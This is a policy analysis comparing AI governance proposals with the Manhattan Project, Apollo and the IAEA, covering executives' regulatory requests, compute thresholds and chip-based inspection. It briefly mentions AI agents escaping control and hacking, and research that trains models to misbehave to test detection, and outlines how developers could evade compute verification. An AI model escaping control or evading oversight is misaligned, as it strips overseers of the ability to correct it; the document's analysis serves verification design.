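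There are still reasons to think more than chance is involved. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders reserved the IAEA comparison for future systems. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he and Altman were talking about products their companies were building and selling. People who want rules for a commercial product will naturally look at how governments regulate other commercial products.

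Politics may have had the same effect. An international authority needs the United States to join it, and the US president had told the UN that he did not want one. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same week in September, proposes complementary national and international standards under American leadership. That is a smaller request than one for an agency with power to inspect and restrict.

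Amodei also shifted his attention towards domestic law. Global coordination was the third step of his September plan, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, observed that Amodei mentioned it only sparingly in November, as though careful work within the United States might be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, precedents such as banking and aviation are seriously incomplete, because they direct attention to national regulators when the difficult part is an agreement with a rival state.

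AI leaders still make larger proposals. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The 2023 post discussed limiting the yearly rate of improvement, which would not cap capability because slow improvement can still reach any level eventually.

Nuclear comparisons have also survived. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published a few days after the UN meeting, Gibbons (2026) argues that they are misdirecting AI policy. She attributes the various comparisons in circulation to analysts generally, so they need not change when chief executives change theirs.

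### Who gains from the requests

Huang's interest is plain enough. Amodei's is harder to work out, because his requests have mixed effects on Anthropic.

The nuclear comparison serves Anthropic's interests about as well as the electricity comparison serves Nvidia's. Nvidia loses customers under a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic sells access to AI models, so it loses little from the ban, which also deprives its Chinese competitors of computing power. Amodei supports three bills to tighten control of chips, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

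Aviation and banking are convenient precedents for an AI company in that both are profitable industries that nobody proposes to abolish. A legislator who thinks of AI as aviation will ask how to make it safe and will probably assume companies should keep building it. People who want a halt have reason to object to that assumption. One of them, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and publicly called for a pause.

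In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei being the one to call for a slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and his argument does not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity. But he points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a possible market of $30 trillion. Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but Karpf does not think agreement among the three men settles whether the industry should police itself.

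The chief executives say they agree with him on that last point. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and Amodei said the risks were bigger than any one company. The dispute is over how much of the eventual system the companies get to design before governments take over.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms for their own safety protocols in an unregulated market. Embedded evaluators are an example of how a company could set those terms. Anthropic designs an arrangement, adopts it, and asks governments to impose it on everyone else. If a government agrees, rivals have to fit a system Anthropic already knows how to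 run.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution are meant to win over investors before the companies list their shares. He says a reputation for safety attracts money to the largest companies and makes them attractive partners for firms such as Nvidia and Google, which can supply the compute, and that this makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow. "They're creating a wall or a moat", he said in Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). Quartz had already noted a commercial side to Amodei's January essay, saying it also reads as a "positioning statement".

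Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that warnings about unproven threats distract people from existing harms. Her examples were the environmental effects of data centres, hacking by AI agents that escape control, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. Her criticism about hacking doesn't fit Amodei's September essay well, since a hacking incident is one of his two reasons for slowing down. Her criticism about warfare is stronger, because militaries already use AI systems to kill people, as she noted, and rules modelled on banking supervision or aircraft testing would do little about that.

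A spokesperson for Anthropic told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI told the AP that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Anthropic's answer is somewhat persuasive against Rolfes. Amodei testified to the Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023, long before the company was preparing to sell shares, so the share sale cannot be the original reason for his position, though it could still affect how forcefully he states it. OpenAI's answer is weaker, because saying that safety starts with the companies will not reassure critics who say the companies want to set their own terms. ABC News also noted that both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls to pace the frontier. That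 does not contradict Amodei, who had said that progress would still seem fast, but it shows how much activity "pacing" allows.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, holds a more hostile version of the self-interest theory. He has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex, an alliance of armed forces and arms makers with too much influence over policy. Sacks applies the comparison to people who worry about AI, which implies that the remedy is to ignore them.

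Some of the requests run against the interests of the companies making them. Altman said that standards should not lock in the leading companies and should support developers who publish their models as well as those who don't. This request does not constrain OpenAI until somebody drafts the standards. Amodei is more specific on two legal questions, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz. He opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would stop states from making their own rules, and wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also says that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm.

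A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would usually ask for a single national rule, which is cheaper to follow than fifty sets of state rules. It would also ask for immunity for companies that comply, which would be worth a great deal to a business facing large and uncertain damages. Amodei asked for the opposite on both points, and this is the best evidence in his proposals against the simplest version of the self-interest theory. These are still only requests, and a company risks little by asking for something that Congress may never pass.

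Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who favours much stronger action on AI risk, partly accepts this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

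## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for AI

Altman, Amodei, Huang and Ng have asked governments to inspect AI companies, test their models, build alongside them or leave them alone. None of those requests would put a government in charge of building AI. The US government ran the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and people who want to repeat those projects for AI usually want the United States to build very advanced systems before China does.

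### How the two projects worked

President Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the work under General Leslie Groves. Nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be quicker to make, so the army paid for both. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, plants at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Scientists tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

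The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, to be spent by 1944, but the final bill was $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times as much. Congress didn't object, because it hardly knew about the project. The secretary of war discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque.

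Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity, so he brought in firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide under federal supervision, as Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, points out. DuPont took a fee of one dollar.

Apollo was also a response to a rival. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and President Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the decade. NASA, a civilian agency, managed the programme, and contractors built the spacecraft. Viewers watched the launches live on television.

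| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working atomic bomb | Astronauts on the Moon and safely back |
| In charge | US Army | NASA |
| Ownership | Government plants, which contractors ran | Government spacecraft, which contractors built |
| Secrecy | Most of Congress did not know | Largely public |
| Budget years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
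| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak workforce, with contractors | About 125,000 | About 400,000 |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation, but NASA spread the money over a longer period and the economy had grown. The Manhattan Project took a smaller share of federal spending than Apollo because the rest of the war was so expensive.

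### Private spending on a larger scale

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI often have an extraordinary sum of money in mind. The companies are already spending more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the capital spending that five of them expect for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company. The total is $828 billion. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so the comparison with the two projects works out like this:

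- $828 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.6 per cent of GDP
- 2.6 per cent ÷ 0.4 per cent ≈ 6.5 times the peak of either project

At today's GDP, 0.4 per cent is about $128 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each expect to spend more than that by themselves.

The $828 billion is the top of the range, and it includes Amazon's warehouses, SpaceX's rockets and data centres outside the United States. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) leaves out SpaceX and puts the other four companies at $720–740 billion, or about 2.3 per cent of GDP. Even if half of that spending had nothing to do with AI in the United States, the rest would be nearly three times the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of GDP.

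Prices have risen by a bit more than half since 2008, so the whole Manhattan Project would cost about $34 billion today, which the five companies spend in about two weeks. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of a single one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. He projects that the American build-out will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's earlier investment booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. The projection assumes that companies complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which they may not manage. They are already borrowing heavily, and he expects the capital spending of five large firms to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time this year.

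A shortage of money is therefore a poor reason for a crash project in 2026. A government programme of $100 billion a year would add only about an eighth to what the five companies spend. Supporters of such a programme need to show that public money would buy something different, or that the government should control work already under way.

### What a crash project implies

A legislator who took the Manhattan Project as a guide would probably draw five conclusions. The government should fund the work, since no company could have made a business of selling atomic bombs. One office should direct it, because central control let Groves fund two bomb fuels at once and move people and materials between them. Staff need security clearances, since a rival could copy what they learn. The programme needs a rival, because fear of a German bomb justified the cost. It also needs a defined endpoint so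 that everyone knows when the work is done.

The United States began the Manhattan Project out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and the United States used the weapons against Japan. This precedent therefore gives little reason to expect a government AI project to slow down once China falls behind.

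The Apollo analogy leads to four of the same conclusions because Apollo also had public money, central direction, a rival and a clear finish line. But it was mostly open and produced no weapon. Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer it for those reasons in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, were responding to a congressional commission that had recommended a Manhattan-style programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

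They argue that a secret, military, centralised project would make the public suspicious of AI, and that people don't adopt technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because of its association with weapons and invisible radiation. They also think that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would make a militarised race with China less likely.

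Chessen and Martell's version of Apollo would be open, but it would still need guarded buildings and vetted staff because they want to protect expensive models from theft.

A bigger difficulty is that their programme no longer has a clear endpoint. It would spread AI through the economy, develop civilian uses such as personalised education, fund neglected research, improve safety and security, build a national data infrastructure, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China. Those may all be worth doing, but Apollo had one overriding aim. Their programme is more like the third effort in the Congressional Research Service comparison, federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it needed private buyers for whatever it developed. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo, and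 people generally regard it as less successful.

### Where AI does not fit

Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who say that the US government was the only customer for atomic bombs and Moon rockets, and that neither project depended on individuals and firms adopting new technology. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to the public while they develop the next ones, and the sales help pay for the development.

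A government that wanted a real Manhattan Project would have to decide whether to let companies keep selling frontier models. Banning the sales would destroy much of the income behind the current spending, while allowing them would leave the government with several well-funded competitors at home. Poneman, who was deputy secretary of energy under President Obama, thinks the analogy quickly fails here because the leading experts, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. DuPont and Union Carbide were also private, but they were working for the army and had no competing bombs to sell.

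*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) makes a broader historical case against the comparison. Some of its arguments have held up better than others.

Martin and Halina first argue that physicists had done most of the necessary science before 1942. The Manhattan Project was mainly engineering, and money bought results because people already understood the principles. They thought AI lacked this foundation because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. That is still largely true, but it matters less now because developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as they add compute and data. Developers can therefore turn money into capability without a theory of why it works. They can't so easily buy assurance that the result is safe, so the objection still applies to safety.

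They also argued that the army could gather an unusual number of experts in one place, many of them refugees from Europe, and that fear of Hitler made the work urgent. AI experts, by contrast, work for competing businesses, and most would refuse to move to a remote government laboratory under strict secrecy. This still seems right, though a war or a serious attack could change it. Their doubt that anyone would match the Manhattan Project's spending on a single AI effort is out of date, since several companies now exceed it every year.

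Everyone at the first bomb test knew that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so others would dispute any company's or government's announcement that it had been achieved. A project could choose a narrower goal, such as a system that can do all the work of an AI research laboratory. That would be easier to test, but it would be an odd endpoint because such a system would immediately start producing better ones.

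Whether it makes sense to speak of a finish line depends on what kind of advantage AI gives. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, so the country that applied it best would gain most, even if another country had invented it. They reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" that would settle a contest between states simply by existing. Their argument is persuasive if AI progress stays gradual enough for rivals to catch up. It is weaker if AI systems can take over AI research, because the first country to reach that point could quickly widen a lead of a few months. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI mostly believe in the second possibility, and the history of the bomb can't show whether they are right.

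Gibbons is more concerned with who has the authority to decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. She sees a similar concentration of power in the frontier companies, where Altman or Amodei can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a nuclear launch, a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it on a large scale. But she thinks the analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of relying on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

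She thinks analysts have also neglected both the comparison between nuclear and AI safety and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She concludes from all three that the US government needs time and room to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A race to a finish line would leave it with less of both.

A crash project would still leave a few people in command, since it would move decisions from a few chief executives to a president or a senior official. That might be more legitimate, because voters can remove a president. But Groves's project shows how little a legislature may learn about a secret programme, and the people who understood the bomb best had little say in its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists at the University of Chicago predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina see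 only one real similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project, which is that the people who build a technology rarely control what governments do with it.

### The case for a government project

The best argument for a crash project is that it could help protect AI models from theft. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights. The government has relevant experience, since the Energy Department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and has protected nuclear secrets for decades. The department now also runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science.

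The Manhattan Project is an awkward example of good security. According to the blog post *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union had at least three successful spies at Los Alamos and tested its own bomb four years after the American one. Stolen model weights would be worse than stolen bomb designs, because a state with enough chips could run the model almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union still had to spend years building plants and producing plutonium. This makes government protection more valuable, but the government doesn't have to own the laboratory to provide it. The government already requires private defence contractors to vet their staff and guard their sites.

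Concentrating compute is another possible benefit. A project with the combined budgets of the five companies would have nearly four times as much to spend as Amazon, the largest of them, though much of the capacity would still have to serve existing customers. A single developer could also slow down for safety reasons without losing ground to an American competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might concentrate compute under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct materials towards national defence. The government could take control of the chips, without formally nationalising a company, and so prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this.

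Supporters also argue that companies neglect some kinds of safety research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the government build highly secure data centres isolated from outside networks, compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety, and sort their work into three tiers. Ordinary products could continue freely. Developers of models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would have to disclose their plans and accept audits. The most dangerous training could happen only in government facilities.

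Researchers there would build models that companies had no commercial reason to build. They could train a model to misbehave and test whether their methods detected the misbehavior, or train one that was less efficient but easier to understand. The aim was to observe dangerous abilities in the laboratory years before they became cheap enough to sell.

The budget in that plan is now too small. GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, so several billion dollars seemed enough to put the government well ahead of the market. The five companies now spend that much in a couple of days, and a government that wanted to stay years ahead of them would need hundreds of billions. The argument about neglected research holds up much better, because no company gains much from training a model to be bad, and studying such a model costs far less than staying ahead of the market.

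Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but describes what would make such a project safer. Congress would create an expert board with the power to block the training of new models. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The leaders would also keep the option of abandoning the race if they found no safe way to win it. Groves had no such board above him, so a government that adopted these safeguards would depart from the Manhattan Project in some of the most important ways.

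### From race to deterrence

A plan to win a race also has to consider what the loser will do. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that people who compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons draw on the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly that followed it, and Cold War deterrence theory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects the Manhattan Project as a model and adapts deterrence theory. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which prepares training data for AI developers.

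Their argument starts from the same premise as the case for a crash project, that superintelligence could give one state lasting dominance over the others. If that is true, they reason, China would try to stop the United States from building it. China could spy on the work, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the worst case, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Each government would know this, so neither would make an open bid for dominance.

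They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and be open enough about their projects that rivals do not attack by mistake. They would still guard model weights, track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and other rogue users, and have the United States make more of its own chips.

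This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI. There is less reason for a crash project if AGI would not be decisive, but if it would be, a rival has a strong reason to sabotage the project. Secrecy protected the original project from sabotage, but a modern one would be much harder to hide. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a data center campus of only 200 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American households, and the largest projects need several times that.

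The comparison with mutual assured destruction is imperfect, however. In the Cold War both sides already had the weapons, and each threatened to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe attacks before a rival has finished its work. Closer precedents are Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Both caused damage, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons programme, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

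A state considering sabotage also has to know when to act. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method, which might matter more. And since private companies do most of the work, China would have to decide whether an ordinary commercial training run counted as an American bid for dominance. It could resort to sabotage even if the United States had never started a crash project.

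## The IAEA and CERN as models for AI

When Altman and his colleagues cited the IAEA in 2023, they had inspection in mind. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a decisive AI system could ask to inspect the rival's data centres instead of sabotaging them. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want countries to do the research together. Both organisations came out of nuclear physics in the 1950s, but the IAEA inspects others' facilities, while CERN builds and runs its own.

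### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first plan for controlling atomic energy went much further than the IAEA does. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and in June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to it. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States promised to give up its bombs once the authority was working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

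The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. It then vetoed the plan itself, according to Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*

The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped work on its own bomb while the United States still had several. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have scrapped its bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was making them.

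In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal for an agency that would share civilian nuclear technology and help keep it out of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, writing for RWTH Aachen, thinks he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. Several of the people involved doubted that anyone could stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

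The IAEA's statute came into force in 1957. It gave the agency nothing like the monopoly Baruch had wanted, and at first its inspectors covered only some nuclear exports.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded governments to go further, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country joined. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts four that stayed out or left and built weapons.

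Altman told the Senate that the IAEA's creation was a successful precedent, but the agency's inspections became a worldwide system only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than two decades after Hiroshima. By then both superpowers had large arsenals and had frightened each other badly. One study that Hatz reviewed concludes that they agreed to limit the spread of weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. AI politics in 2023 looked more like nuclear politics in 1946, because one country was ahead and its rival had little reason to accept a freeze.

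### How safeguards work

Getting the material for a nuclear bomb is harder than designing one, so the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium, which are fairly rare and give off radiation that instruments can detect.

1. A government declares where its nuclear material is and how much there is.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with the material.
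4. If the two do not match, the agency asks for an explanation and may measure again.

The accounts work much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors find 88.5, then 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for. No plant can weigh everything perfectly, so the gap may only be measurement error, and the IAEA needs a standard for how much missing material matters.

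The IAEA's "significant quantity" is its estimate of how much material somebody would need to make one nuclear weapon. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Baker reports that critics think these amounts are too high and that a competent designer could build a weapon with an eighth to a half as much.

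Inspectors count containers, weigh them, scan them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They also put tamper-evident seals on stored material and leave cameras running between visits. They return after one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and make some visits at random times.

Inspectors don't have to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a government wants to divert 8 kilograms. It could empty four cans. Inspectors would then need to quickly weigh 44 random cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. Or the government could take 200 grams from each of 40 cans, which a rough scale might miss, but precise measurements of five random cans would expose the theft about 93 per cent of the time. The IAEA uses both kinds of check and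 aims for a detection rate of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

The IAEA's verification work is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The 2022 budget for it was about $150 million, less than half of one per cent of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI campus.

### What the agency cannot do

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq followed the rules at its declared sites but came close to making a weapon at secret ones. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted it, but many have not.

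Even with the protocol, the agency has no systematic way of finding a hidden plant. Baker thinks tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable. Inspectors make those tips believable to other governments, which might not trust an accusation from a rival's spies. Writing in 2023, he found no known major failure of this stronger system.

The IAEA also cannot punish anybody severely. It can withdraw its technical help, ask for materials back and suspend a member's privileges. It reports serious cases to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and governments decide what to do. The treaty sets no penalties. The agency may report a state to the Council for refusing an inspection, even without proof that the state has diverted material, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the action it proposes.

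IAEA inspectors report what they find, but governments decide how to respond. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declarations did not add up, and the agency referred the case to the Security Council the following year. North Korea still announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq's case, the agency's director told the Council in 2003 that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway.

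An exact copy of the IAEA would also exempt the United States and China, where companies do most frontier AI development, from mandatory full inspections. People who propose an IAEA for AI rarely mention this defect. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, let inspectors into some civilian sites voluntarily. OpenAI's leaders wanted inspectors in the largest AI projects, which are mostly American, so they were asking the strongest states to accept a requirement that the treaty does not impose on them.

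### Counting chips

An AI inspectorate would need something to measure, and most proposals use compute, counted in operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations for one training run, the figure in the 2023 White House executive order that Ng criticised and President Trump later revoked.

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work.

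- 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Together with their servers and cooling, 29,000 such chips would draw around 40 megawatts, which a company could not easily hide from satellites, the local electricity supplier or its own staff. A lower threshold would also cover smaller clusters, which would be easier to hide.

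| Operations in the training run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10²² | 290 | 3 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses the two lowest figures. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which helps to explain the limit. But 290 chips fit in a few dozen servers, which a government could hide in an ordinary office building, so a stricter threshold gives more protection only if inspectors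 can search many more places.

Inspectors who visited a declared data centre could count its chips, record serial numbers, install cameras and check later that the chips were still there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments could start doing this immediately, given access to the buildings. Inspectors could also read the electricity meter.

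Inspectors could not tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and its owner would have commercial reasons to keep the details secret. It would be especially hard to catch developers who spread a training run over many small sites, or who did more of the work after the main run by refining the model or giving it more computing time for each answer.

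*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might verify more. It divides the task in two, as nuclear inspectors do. For declared computing, a company would say which model it trained, and with what code and data. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Power sensors, or devices that read the traffic between chips, would show whether the data centre had also done work that the company hadn't declared.

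This method counts chip-days the way the IAEA counts kilograms of nuclear material. If a company has 29,000 chips for 100 days but can account for only 2.6 million of the 2.9 million chip-days, the missing tenth would be enough for a secret training run of about 10²⁵ operations. The accounts would therefore have to be accurate to within a few per cent, and idle or broken chips would make that harder.

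To find undeclared computing, inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, much as the IAEA does. These methods are available now. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around technical verification methods until engineers make substantial progress, because many of the devices have not been built or properly tested.

The most serious weakness in a compute threshold is that AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not change in this way. If better methods cut the computing requirement to a third each year, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 3,200 in two years and 360 in four. An inspectorate that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would be monitoring the wrong projects long before then.

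*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly lower the compute threshold. They would run a fixed set of ability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. This would keep the threshold up to date, but each cut would bring more companies, universities and countries under inspection. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The IAEA has no comparable power over physicists. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips, and many researchers who would accept inspectors in a data centre would object to them.

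### Objections to an inspectorate

Security researchers Afina and Lewis argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that software is almost impossible to contain. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, that leave measurable traces. A trained AI model leaves no such traces and is easy to copy.

The usual reply is that training a frontier model takes physical equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that officials can detect large amounts of compute, measure it and deny people access to it, and that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Baker adds that nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The location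 of a data centre is less sensitive than that. He estimates that inspecting chips would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear material, or less.

Each side is right about a different stage. Chips are easy to count while a developer is training a model. Once the model exists, a thief or a company that publishes its weights can spread it to people with far fewer chips, and inspectors cannot recall the copies. Inspection could delay dangerous models but would do little about those already in circulation. Afina and Lewis would prefer a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products, and an international expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

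A second objection is that governments controlled most nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies develop AI. This difference is a bigger obstacle to negotiation than to inspection. The IAEA already audits private installations, and governments require the operators to keep records of their nuclear material. But a company with shareholders may lobby against a treaty that its own government wants.

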